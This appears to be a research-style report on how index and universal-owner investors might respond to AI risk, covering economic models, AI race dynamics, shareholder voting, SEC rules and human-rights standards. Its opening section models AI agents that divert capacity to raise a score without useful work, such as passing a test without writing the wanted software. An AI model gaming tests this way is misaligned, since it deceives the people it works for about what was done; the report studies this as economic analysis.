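An investor who owns every company could improve on the market if each company ignores its own contribution to a common danger. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which this happens. Companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which value both the company's profit and a score they can raise without doing useful work. For example, a programming agent might pass a test without writing the software its owner wanted. Pinter calls capacity used this way "diverted".

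The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the likelier a common loss becomes. Its probability is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*),

where *X* is the total capacity diverted and *ξ* is how sensitive the risk is to it. If the loss occurs, it destroys the same fraction of everyone's income. Each company is too small to change *q* noticeably, so its owner takes the risk as given, like the weather, when deciding how much AI capacity to buy.

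Market prices partly limit diversion. When agents divert more capacity, companies have less use for workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. But the common risk increases diversion, because a likelier loss lowers the profit an agent can expect from useful work and leaves its test score unchanged. With one set of parameter values, the economy could settle with agents diverting either 3% or 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

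Pinter then compares what an extra unit of AI capacity is worth to the company that buys it with what it is worth to everyone when all companies buy more. The difference has three parts:

- *The price effect.* When all companies expand, they compete for workers and drive up wages. Useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected.
- *The incentive effect.* The extra diversion raises the common risk, which encourages agents to divert still more and reduces useful output.
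- *The direct risk effect.* The extra diversion makes it likelier that everyone loses part of their income.

In an economy with one sector, all three effects are harmful as long as agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk to diversion does not run out of control. Companies therefore buy too much AI capacity, and a small cut by all of them makes people better off. In Pinter's numerical example, the best amount is 14% below what companies choose. The cut has to be coordinated, because a company that cut back alone would give up profitable output and barely change the risk.

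Pinter has a government planner in mind, but an investor who owned every company would notice the same three effects. That investor might even want to cut AI capacity too much. In Pinter's main examples, workers receive 40% of output while the owners pay for all the AI capacity, so an owner who counts only dividends sees the full cost of the last unit of capacity but only 60% of what it produces.

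With two sectors, cutting AI capacity can do harm. Suppose one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and customers need both. If device makers add AI capacity, they produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce, and its price rises. Software agents then have more reason to do useful work. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the software sector but only 0.25% in the device sector. An extra unit of capacity for software raises total diversion by 0.63 units, while an extra unit for devices lowers it by 0.02. People would be better off with less AI in software and slightly more in devices.

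Pinter tested the reversal in 27 cases that differed in how much the agents valued their scores, and expanding the device sector helped in 25 of them. The reversal disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other. A small charge on AI capacity in both sectors helped in all 27 cases, because reducing capacity in software did more good than reducing it in devices did harm. An investor who could not tell the sectors apart would therefore do better by asking for modest restraint in both than by picking one at random.

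Pinter also finds that investors could more safely ask companies to move a little money from AI capacity to checking their agents' work. This would reduce diversion and risk with almost no loss of useful output. Spending more on checks without cutting capacity might not help, because companies would produce more, wages would rise, and owners might already be buying more checks than is worthwhile.

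It's hard to know how large these effects are. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates for the yearly chance of a common loss ranged from 0.1% to 1.3%, with very little feedback from risk to diversion. These are guesses about an imaginary group of software companies, and they concern losses of 10 to 20% of income, which would be a severe depression but would not wipe out the stock market.

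### Would common owners slow the AI race?

A universal owner has little reason to care which company wins the AI race, since Alphabet's gain from overtaking Microsoft is largely Microsoft's loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much this rivalry could matter, using a model in which three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the value of all three.

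Racing laboratories spend half their computing power on this research and take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. A rule for all three laboratories that maximised their combined value would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. The rule leaves out customers and everyone who would die, so it is close to what an investor with equal stakes in all three would want on purely financial grounds.

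The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce the risk before each side accepts it. Gan measures this reduction in cumulative hazard, which is about the same as probability when the risk is small. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points: 0.25 to make up for the later profits, 0.5 because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because it fears losing the prize to a rival.

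The 75% risk comes from a scenario, not from data, and Gan chose the strength of the rivalry so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The finding that rivalry matters most therefore partly follows from these assumptions. If the risk is 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but rivalry explains less than half of the difference on average. The result also depends on safety research being productive during the extra time. If the research produced no new knowledge, the laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

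Investors would reduce the risk much less by restraining one company than by restraining all of them. If one laboratory slowed to the speed set by the common rule, the other two would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 57%. Asking only for more safety research would also achieve less, because the laboratories would race faster. If all three raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk would fall only to 54%.

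Companies might sometimes slow down without their owners' help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents another model, in which profit-maximising companies race when the danger is low, but moving slowly together becomes a stable outcome as the danger rises. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, so a shared owner might help just by convincing each company that the others will hold back. Patience also favours moving slowly in this model, which is a reason to prefer owners such as pension funds that can wait decades for their returns.

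None of this helps unless companies act on their common owners' interests, though they might do so without being told to. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* points out that an investor who owns only one company pushes it to compete harder, but that common owners have no reason to, and that executives who answer mostly to common owners notice the lack of pressure. Researchers have also found that top managers' wealth depends less on their own company's performance where common ownership is more widespread.

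Economists have looked for the effects in airlines and banking. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership made US airline tickets 3 to 7% more expensive. Azar and other colleagues linked it to higher fees and lower interest on bank deposits. BlackRock, whose business this research threatened, published a paper disputing it, but independent economists have raised doubts too. The airline study used a measure that combined who owned the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Passenger shares can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. When Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated the two in 2022, they found that passenger shares, not ownership, explained the link with fares. Economists at the Federal Reserve found only small effects in banking, some in the opposite direction.

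The AI industry shows little sign that common owners slow a race. The three big index managers were among the largest shareholders in Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon well before the AI boom, and these companies still compete fiercely to build data centres. Perhaps they would have raced even faster with separate owners, but any effect has been too weak to prevent spending of around $650 billion in a year. No investor matches the common owner in Gan's calculation, who has equal stakes in every laboratory and the power to set their speed. Founders control Alphabet and Meta, OpenAI is not listed, and Chinese developers have mostly different shareholders.

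If common ownership did soften competition, customers would probably pay higher prices. In an industry with 10% profit margins, raising prices by 10% doubles profits as long as customers keep buying. Executives who wanted to please a common owner would find raising prices much easier than preventing a catastrophe, and the profits would arrive immediately. They could also agree not to compete for engineers, which would hold down pay.

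Defenders of universal ownership reply that high prices hurt the other companies in the portfolio. This is partly true of AI, because many of its customers are businesses. If a bank pays $1 million more for AI, an investor who owns the same fraction of the bank and the AI company gains nothing. But when a person pays more for a monthly subscription, the investor gains, because the loss falls outside the portfolio.

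A slower race need not raise prices, though. Gan points out that a laboratory that does less research has more computing power left for customers. Gan also distinguishes limits on the speed of research from agreements on prices or output. Antitrust law may still restrict how companies or their shareholders arrange such limits.

Weaker competition could even make AI less safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies invest more in safety when they compete on it, so removing that competition can lower their investment. Strong competition for customers can also lower it, because companies then have less profit to spend on safety. An investor who wants safer AI should therefore ask companies to stop racing on capabilities but keep competing on safety, while one who wants only higher profits may be satisfied if they stop competing on price.

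## What can large index investors do about AI companies, and what have they done?

An index fund's manager can't credibly threaten to sell Microsoft or Nvidia, but it can vote on their directors and on other shareholders' proposals, and talk to executives in private. How much this achieves depends on who holds the votes, which varies widely among AI companies.

### Who holds the votes at each company

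Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon have ordinary shares with one vote each. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together probably control about a fifth of the votes at each company. Technology companies' directors won 94.3% of the vote on average in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). If all three managers switched from supporting a typical Microsoft director to opposing her, her support would fall to about 74%. To remove her, they would need allies with another quarter of the votes.

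The founders' special shares at Alphabet and Meta carry ten votes each. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), founders had 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet's 2026 meeting and 60.8% at Meta's, despite owning less than a fifth of either company. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes, which index funds have to buy like any others.

Index funds own OpenAI only indirectly, mainly through Microsoft, because OpenAI is not listed. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, so even Microsoft can't choose the board. Before Anthropic listed, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to pick a majority of its directors, leaving ordinary shareholders to pick the rest. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Elon Musk held most of the votes at SpaceX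 before it listed.

Shareholders' votes therefore carry more weight at the companies that supply chips and computing power than at most of the companies that train leading models. Shareholders still have some influence over the developers through their suppliers. Microsoft supplies computing power to OpenAI, and Amazon supplies it to Anthropic, so shareholders could ask Microsoft and Amazon to deal only with developers that let outsiders test their models.

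Managers could also try to get more votes at future AI companies by lobbying index providers. In 2017, after Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped admitting new companies with several share classes to the S&P 500. It dropped the ban in 2023. If the ban returned, a founder who wants index funds to buy the company's shares would have a reason to give up special voting rights.

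### What a vote can achieve

Voting against a director is the strongest of these tools, but shareholders rarely use it to remove anyone. Boardroom Alpha (2026) tracked 8,167 votes on directors in 2026 and found that only 18 directors received less than half the vote. At most companies with a majority-vote rule, a director who falls below half has to offer to resign. The most common reason for losing was sitting on too many boards. The director with the least support, 16% at the manufacturer Jabil, was also running another company.

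A shareholder proposal is a request on the company's ballot, usually for a report or a policy change. Most proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes. Only about 7% of the proposals that went to a vote in 2026 won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Cooley found that proposals about how a company is governed averaged 34% support, while those on social issues averaged 15%.

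Social proposals that the advisory firm ISS recommended averaged 34% support, and those it opposed averaged 10%. Cooley points out that this is only a correlation, and that ISS and the investors may both favor better proposals.

In private meetings, a manager can ask a company for things that are not on the ballot and explain how it decides its votes. Outsiders can rarely tell what a manager asked for or whether the company changed anything as a result. US securities law also limits how hard a large manager can push in these meetings.

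### When does a large investor stop counting as passive?

Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed US company has to disclose it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) explains the two ways to do this. An investor who doesn't intend to influence control of the company can file a short form, Schedule 13G. One who does must file Schedule 13D, which is much longer and has to be updated within two business days of any material change. Each of the three big managers owns more than 5% of hundreds of companies, so losing access to the short form would be expensive.

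In February 2025, SEC staff took a stricter view of what counts as influence. A manager could now lose the right to use the short form if it told a company that it would oppose the directors unless they adopted its recommendation. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly cut back their meetings with companies. Investors then adapted, for example by sending agendas in advance and opening conversations with disclaimers, according to Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs aim to clarify the impact* (2026).

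The staff relaxed this position somewhat on 2 September 2026, in three answers that supplement the earlier guidance (Goodwin, *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications of Shareholder Engagement*, 2026). *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage* (Freedman, Mantel and Astore, 2026) reproduces the answers in full. A manager doesn't lose the short form merely by attending a meeting the company requested, asking the company to clarify its disclosures, or telling a dissident shareholder how it thinks about a topic. None of the answers covers a meeting the manager calls to demand a change.

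BlackRock can ask Microsoft to explain what it has published about testing its models without risking its right to file the short form. If Microsoft asks why BlackRock opposed a director last year, BlackRock can also answer. But BlackRock would risk that right if it said it would oppose the chair unless an outside body tests every new model. It would run less risk by publishing a general policy of opposing directors at companies without independent tests and applying it to every company.

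The SEC published its report on the 2021 ExxonMobil vote a month later. After investigating for a year, it decided not to charge BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street, but it expressed "serious concerns" about some managers in the climate alliance that had supported Engine No. 1. It warned that a manager could endanger its passive status by belonging to a group that aims to replace a particular company's directors. Almazora notes that the report also describes pension funds in the alliance pressing the managers to be tougher, so at least some managers felt pressure from asset owners as well as from companies.

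Smaller investors have more freedom. Norway's wealth fund owns between 1% and 2% of most large companies, and few pension funds own close to 5% of Microsoft. Investors of this size can demand what they like without filing either form, as long as they act alone. If several investors agree to act together, US law treats them as one owner and adds up their holdings.

These limits may not last, because they come mostly from the SEC's interpretation of a rule that leaves a lot to judgment, and a later commission could interpret it differently. In October 2026 the commission had only two members, both Republicans.

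### Who can put a proposal on the ballot?

Most index managers don't write shareholder proposals, so they depend on others to submit proposals they can vote on. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held $2,000 of stock for three years can require the company to print a proposal, unless one of several exceptions applies. SEC staff used to tell companies whether they thought an exception applied. The staff largely stopped doing this for the 2026 season and made the change permanent in August, as Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids* reports.

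In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five, the proposers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon objected to seven proposals, and none of them reached the ballot. Alphabet objected to only one, and Meta to none. Across the market, *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026) counted 334 votes in the year to June 2026, down from 391 the year before and 627 the year before that.

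In September, the SEC (2026) went further and proposed to abolish the rule, leaving shareholders' rights to state law and each company's own documents. Opponents include James McRitchie, the shareholder who sued Meta. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) was still urging Congress to resist the proposal on 1 December.

State law could be much more restrictive. Texas lets a company limit proposals to shareholders who own $1 million of its stock or 3% of its votes, and who solicit investors holding at least two-thirds of the votes. SpaceX is a Texas company. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that ExxonMobil's shareholders approved a move there in 2026, but predicts that most companies without ties to Texas or large insider holdings will stay where they are. BlackRock could easily meet the Texas test, but most of the small funds, unions and campaign groups that now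 write proposals could not. If the federal rule goes, fund managers who have so far waited for other people's proposals may have to write their own or have none to vote on.

### Antitrust law and duties to clients

The states' coal lawsuit against the three managers has made joint campaigns riskier. A federal judge allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed in August 2025. *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* (Prentice and Kerber, 2026) reports that Republican politicians have made the same complaint about managers' environmental and social campaigns in general.

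Investors who jointly told Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to train models more slowly could expect a similar lawsuit, because they would be asking competitors to produce less. A single manager that asked each company for independent safety tests would be harder to challenge in court. A request from universal owners to all the laboratories would be the most useful for slowing the AI race, but it would also carry the most legal risk.

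Political pressure may also push managers towards AI. Bernd (2026) reports in *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* that BlackRock has regained favour with the Republicans who run Texas, while spending heavily on data centres and the gas plants that power them. A manager with money in data centres has another reason to want AI companies to grow quickly.

Fiduciary duty also limits how managers vote. A manager must understand what the client wants from the investment, investigate enough to avoid relying on false information, vote in the client's best interest, and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The manager of an S&P 500 fund can argue that the fund's investors gain if a safety measure protects the other companies they own, but this is harder to argue for a technology fund.

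This duty does not require an index manager to vote. In December 2026, the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that a manager and an index fund may agree, with the fund's informed consent, that the manager will not vote at all, only abstain, or vote only on certain matters. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3% of company meetings would fail to reach the minimum attendance if index funds did not participate.

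Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that the SEC also approved mirror voting, in which a manager votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Suppose the three managers hold 20% of a company's votes, and 45% of the other votes favour a safety proposal. If the managers support it, it passes with 56%. If they mirror the others, it fails with 45%. By mirroring, the managers stay out of politics but give up their power to decide a close vote.

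### Passing votes to savers

Managers can also reduce their own power by letting clients choose how to vote. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run programmes in which investors in certain funds choose a voting policy from a short list. The manager votes each investor's portion of the fund's shares according to that policy. Some large institutions can cast their own votes directly.

A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would direct about 37 votes at Nvidia and 11 at Microsoft. If savers with a tenth of the money in the three managers' funds chose policies that favoured AI safety proposals, they would move about 2% of the vote at each company. That could matter in a close contest, but one manager could move much more of the vote by changing its default policy.

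The menus are also poorly suited to AI risk because they offer general approaches, such as following the board's advice or favouring environmental and social proposals. A saver who wants independent tests of AI models but has no opinion on carbon reporting has to choose a whole package, which may not include the vote they want on AI. Most savers will probably never look at the options.

Client voting could weaken pressure for safety. If savers with half of a manager's shares choose to vote with the board, the manager has half as many votes behind it in private meetings with the company. This is a loss if the manager would have used those votes well, but not if it would have sided with the board anyway.

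### What shareholders have voted on

More than ten AI proposals went to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026, the most so far. Average support has fallen as the number has grown, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis.

The averages understate outside investors' support because they include the founders' votes. If founders with 52.9% of Alphabet's votes oppose a proposal, it can't get more than 47.1%, so dividing the published result by 47.1% gives a rough estimate of support among everyone else. For Meta, the divisor is 39.2%. This assumes that the founders voted against the proposal and that every other shareholder voted. Many don't vote, so support among the outside shareholders who did was probably higher. The table applies this method to the 2026 results that Glass Lewis reports, and includes two proposals for equal voting rights as a comparison.

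| Company | Request in 2026 | Votes in favour | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on risks from improper use of outside data in AI | 12.3% | 26% |
| Meta | The same | 10.2% | 26% |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions goals | 18.4% | Not applicable |
| Alphabet | A similar report | 7.4% | 16% |
| Meta | A similar report | 6.9% | 18% |
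| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 8% |
| Amazon | Create a council of workers to advise on AI | Almost none | Not applicable |
| Alphabet | One vote for every share | 31.2% | 66% |
| Meta | One vote for every share | 26.5% | 68% |

The request about data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. The request got much more support than most proposals from conservative groups, which averaged 5% of the vote across the market. Its support barely changed from 2025, when it won 12.4% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta. A similar request from the group won more than a third of the vote in December 2024 at Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote.

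Founder control can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave out a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if support in the latest vote was below 15%. Alphabet and Meta could therefore drop the data request in 2027, even though about a quarter of their outside shareholders want the report. Amazon couldn't use this exception against the emissions request because it won 20.1% in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026.

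The AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes cover subjects including deepfakes, discrimination by AI systems, the effect of AI advertising on human rights, training data, and data centres' energy needs. None is about catastrophe, and none asked a company to show that it could keep control of its models or to stop them helping someone build a biological weapon. The closest was the request for Alphabet's audit committee to oversee AI, which would have covered any kind of risk. Glass Lewis suggests that investors were worried about adding work to an already busy committee, and that they leave boards to organise themselves unless something has clearly gone wrong.

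We can also infer a little from these totals about how the three big managers voted. If all three had supported the proposal for an emissions report at Amazon, it should have received more than 20% of the vote from their shares alone, so at least one of them probably did not. If their stake in Alphabet is typical, they hold about a fifth of its ordinary shares, so they can't have cast most of their votes for the audit committee proposal.

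Norway's fund has been more willing to support such requests. In 2024 it backed a proposal that Apple publish a report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote, one of the highest shares for an AI proposal at any large company, but it too did not cover catastrophic risks.

Some investors with smaller holdings are voting differently from the founders and the largest managers. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from an American shareholder-advocacy group, counts 18 AI proposals across the market in 2025. Eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five of those won more than 30%. A board would probably take notice if 30% of the independent vote went against it on a safety question, but nobody has yet put such a question to shareholders.

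### What investors have written down about AI

Majority Action also found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their published voting policies. A manager could still oppose a director over AI under a general rule about overseeing risk. Publishing a policy costs little and is among the legally safest things a manager can do, so index managers' weak incentives to spend money on stewardship don't fully explain why their policies don't mention AI.

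Majority Action's brief mostly describes funds that have gone further than others and was not meant to survey every investor. These funds include two smaller American pension funds, San Francisco's and Vermont's. Both expect boards to explain how they oversee AI, but consider voting against directors only after poor oversight has materially hurt shareholders. That may work for a data leak, but a fund that waits for proof of harm would vote too late to help prevent a catastrophe.

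The British pension manager Railpen will consider opposing a director when a company has weak controls and there is evidence of "egregious social impact". That standard covers harm to people who own no shares, but it applies only after harm has appeared. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's fund, wants companies to take precautions in advance by putting extra controls on AI systems that could pose particularly severe risks, keeping humans in effective control, and having outsiders verify the systems regularly. Legal & General, a large British manager, asks companies to name a board member or committee responsible for AI and to consider outside assessments of high-risk systems.

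Norges Bank's text comes closest to a policy on catastrophic risk, although it applies to AI in general and sets no standard that a company could clearly fail to meet. A stricter version might commit the fund to voting against the chair of any company that releases a leading model without publishing the results of outside tests for dangerous abilities.

Railpen has also published a guide for other investors, *Achieving effective AI governance*, written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. The guide sorts good practice into four areas: governance, strategy, risk management and public reporting. It advises investors to first identify which of their companies face the most AI risk, then use this framework to question those companies, and consider lobbying governments for better rules. Railpen has not yet offered evidence that companies that score well on the framework cause less harm.

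Railpen calls itself a universal owner and cites Quigley's work on the idea. Yet its guide deals with short- and medium-term risks, because it considers AI's long-term capabilities and dangers almost unknown. Railpen promises to keep watching longer-term developments, but the guide leaves out the danger that universal-owner theory gives the strongest reason to act on. Railpen manages about £34 billion, so it has little power over Microsoft.

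Other investors have chosen easier subjects or smaller companies. CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, asked 18 companies in 2025 how AI would affect their workers. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, concentrates on small and medium-sized software firms, partly because their executives are easier to meet. It argues that these firms decide how AI reaches most users. Focusing on them is reasonable if the main worry is biased or carelessly made products, but not if the main worry is what a leading laboratory might build.

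Some managers are also handing voting to AI. Majority Action reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are replacing outside voting advisers with their own AI systems. An SEC official suggested in January 2026 that AI agents could both recommend and cast votes. This would make it cheap to study every ballot, which index managers have long struggled to do. But a system trained on past votes and ordinary financial measures would probably repeat index managers' habit of siding with company management, and it might ignore the harm a company does to the rest of the portfolio.

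### Sixty-four investors and 76 companies

The largest joint effort so far is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the nonprofit World Benchmarking Alliance set up in 2022. By November 2025 it had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management, less than BlackRock alone manages. Small groups of members contact technology companies and ask them to publish ethical principles for AI, explain how they apply those principles and who oversees AI, and assess AI's effect on human rights.

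The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 52 of 76 companies, or 68%, had responded "in some way" since 2022. Responses of any quality counted, so a company could be included without agreeing to anything. The largest American cloud companies, which matter most for AI risk, were among the hardest to talk to.

There is better evidence that the coalition influenced what companies publish. In its first year and a half, 19 of the 44 companies it contacted published AI principles for the first time. Among all the companies the Alliance tracks, now 200, the number with such principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 71 in 2024. If none of the 44 had principles at the start, the rest of the increase came from about 19 of more than 120 other companies. So about 43% of the companies under pressure published principles, compared with roughly 15% of the others over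 a longer period. Some companies also told investors that the coalition had prompted them to act or led them to act sooner.

The comparison is rough because investors may have picked companies that were about to publish AI principles anyway. Principles are also easy to write, and the share that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53% over the past few years, even as more companies adopted principles. The coalition found it much harder to learn what companies did to put their principles into practice.

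### Which dangers do companies acknowledge?

Investors who want to question a company about AI often start with what it has published. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any recognition of 24 AI risks. They took the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. The documents included an annual report from every company. An AI model sorted the relevant passages, and people checked every result.

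The study counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. Despite its title, the study therefore doesn't measure whether companies reduce these risks. A company might do nothing about a risk it acknowledges, or manage a risk well without mentioning it publicly.

Even by this lenient standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus eight percentage points. Five risks made up more than half of the acknowledgements: discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud, loss of privacy, and harm to human creative work.

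Companies were least likely to acknowledge the dangers that matter most to a universal owner. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Almost no company of any kind mentioned the risk that competition leads developers to neglect safety, or that AI gains abilities that could enable mass harm. The study doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was publicly listed when the sample was chosen.

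The researchers compared these results with the judgments of 272 experts on AI risk, who rated competition and dangerous abilities among the most severe risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as a million deaths. Railpen notes that Google's shareholders lost $100 billion in one day after its chatbot made a factual error. A fall in a share price isn't the same as a loss to society, but the comparison shows that some of these catastrophes would be far smaller than those that could wipe out a portfolio.

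Shareholders' proposals and companies' disclosures both deal mainly with discrimination, data and other harms that have already happened, and rarely with the dangers that experts consider most severe. A large index manager could start modestly by asking for better disclosure, since the SEC's guidance clearly allows questions about what a company has published.

There is some evidence from climate policy that disclosure can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies required to start reporting their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. But the British government made that reporting compulsory, and anyone can compare companies' emissions in tonnes. Investors have no equivalent unit for the chance that a company loses control of an AI system, so they would have to ask for something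 more specific, such as the results of outside tests.

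## How do international standards and Norway's wealth fund judge an investor's link to harm?

Two international texts set out what an investor should do when a company it partly owns harms people. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from the governments of about 50 mostly rich countries, and have taken the same approach to human rights since that year. Companies have no legal obligation to follow either text, but governments that adopt the OECD Guidelines must run an office, called a National Contact Point, that hears complaints. Both texts cover pension funds and asset managers as well as ordinary companies, but give individual savers no duties.

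### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

A business can cause a harm, contribute to it or be directly linked to it, and its duties depend on which of these applies. Suppose a private security firm finds peaceful protesters with face-recognition software that a technology company adapted for the job, then unlawfully detains them. An index fund owns shares in the technology company.

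| Connection to the harm | Who has it here | What that business should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it | The security firm | Stop, and compensate the victims or otherwise put things right |
| Contributing to it | The technology company | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help to put things right |
| Being directly linked to it | The index fund | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

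The fund is linked to the detentions because it has a business relationship with a company involved in them, even if its stake is tiny and its money didn't help anyone carry them out. The link therefore doesn't depend on whether an investor who makes no difference can be complicit. Under the standards, a linked investor hasn't necessarily done anything wrong and doesn't owe the victims compensation, but it has a duty to act now.

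An investor can also contribute to a harm. Under OECD guidance from 2018, a business contributes if it causes, helps or encourages another to do harm, as long as its part is more than minor. A large manager that pressed Microsoft to skip safety tests and release a model sooner could meet that test. Prolonged inaction might meet it too. The UN human rights office advised in 2017 that a bank could eventually count as contributing if it knew about a client's abuses and took no reasonable steps over a long period. A manager that routinely votes with the board and never asks about the danger is harder to classify.

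Both texts cover harms that haven't happened yet. A business that can't deal with every risk at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. An AI catastrophe would come first on all three counts. But investors would still have to decide whether a particular company's research creates that danger, and the standards contain little guidance on how to do so.

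### The complaint over POSCO

In 2012, campaigners from India, South Korea, the Netherlands and Norway tested whether these duties apply to small shareholders. POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker, planned a $12 billion steelworks in the Indian state of Odisha, which the campaigners said would displace more than 20,000 people. They complained about POSCO to the South Korean contact point, and about two of its investors to the Norwegian and Dutch contact points. One was Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, which held about 0.9% of POSCO through the country's wealth fund. The other was APG, which manages money for ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees.

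Norges Bank argued that the OECD Guidelines didn't apply to minority shareholders. The Norwegian contact point disagreed in May 2013 and found that the bank had breached the Guidelines by refusing to cooperate with the complaint and by having no strategy for human rights risks other than child labour at the companies it invested in. APG joined talks with the campaigners and agreed to use its influence on POSCO. Also in 2013, the UN human rights office confirmed that the Guiding Principles cover minority shareholdings.

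The Norwegian contact point found Norges Bank in breach for how it ran its own affairs, not for helping to displace anyone. The bank could have avoided this finding by cooperating and having a proper strategy, even if POSCO had ignored the bank. The South Korean contact point dismissed the complaint about POSCO itself. POSCO gave up the project in 2017 after years of protests and trouble securing iron ore, and it is hard to tell whether investor pressure contributed.

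After POSCO, a manager with 1% of Nvidia can't argue that its stake is too small to create any duty. But it could probably meet the standard by looking for serious risks, asking Nvidia about them and voting accordingly, even if Nvidia changed nothing.

### When is a company too important to sell?

If an investor can't use its influence to reduce the harm, it should consider selling. The Guiding Principles list several things to weigh first: how much influence the investor has, how severe the harm is, whether leaving would damage people's rights, and whether the relationship is "crucial". A relationship is crucial if it provides something essential that the business can't reasonably get elsewhere. For example, a carmaker with only one possible brake supplier may have to keep buying from it for a while. As long as the supplier's abuse continues, the carmaker must be able to show that it is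 still trying to reduce the harm, and must accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

OECD guidance for institutional investors applies this idea to shares. A single company will seldom be crucial, but a whole category, such as very large energy companies, might be if a portfolio needs it for adequate diversification. Some large managers that say they follow the international standards now rely on this passage to argue that a fund tracking a global index can't realistically sell the biggest technology companies, so its responsibility ends with voting and meetings.

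In *Index investors can't shirk responsibility on big tech, AI and human rights* (March 2026), Pachoud and Grova called this a possible but dangerous reading of the guidance. Both have worked on the UN's business and human rights programme, Pachoud as an adviser to the official who led the drafting of the Guiding Principles. They argue that a crucial relationship changes the order of the steps an investor should take but doesn't remove any of them. They say the investor should state its expectations publicly, join other investors, vote against management and file proposals, then turn to regulators or courts. If the harm is severe and all of this fails, it should reconsider staying invested.

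They also object that owning an index is a choice. Whoever wrote the fund's mandate could have chosen a different index, allowed the manager to change the weights or left out a sector. If influence fails and the mandate rules out selling, they want the investor to reconsider the mandate. Otherwise, investors' duties would be weakest for the companies that can do the most damage.

The OECD passage supports Pachoud and Grova more strongly than they claim. It mostly applies to categories, so it gives an investor little excuse for not selling Microsoft if the investor could keep Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The excuse is stronger if all five companies are doing the same thing, because selling them all would change the portfolio much more.

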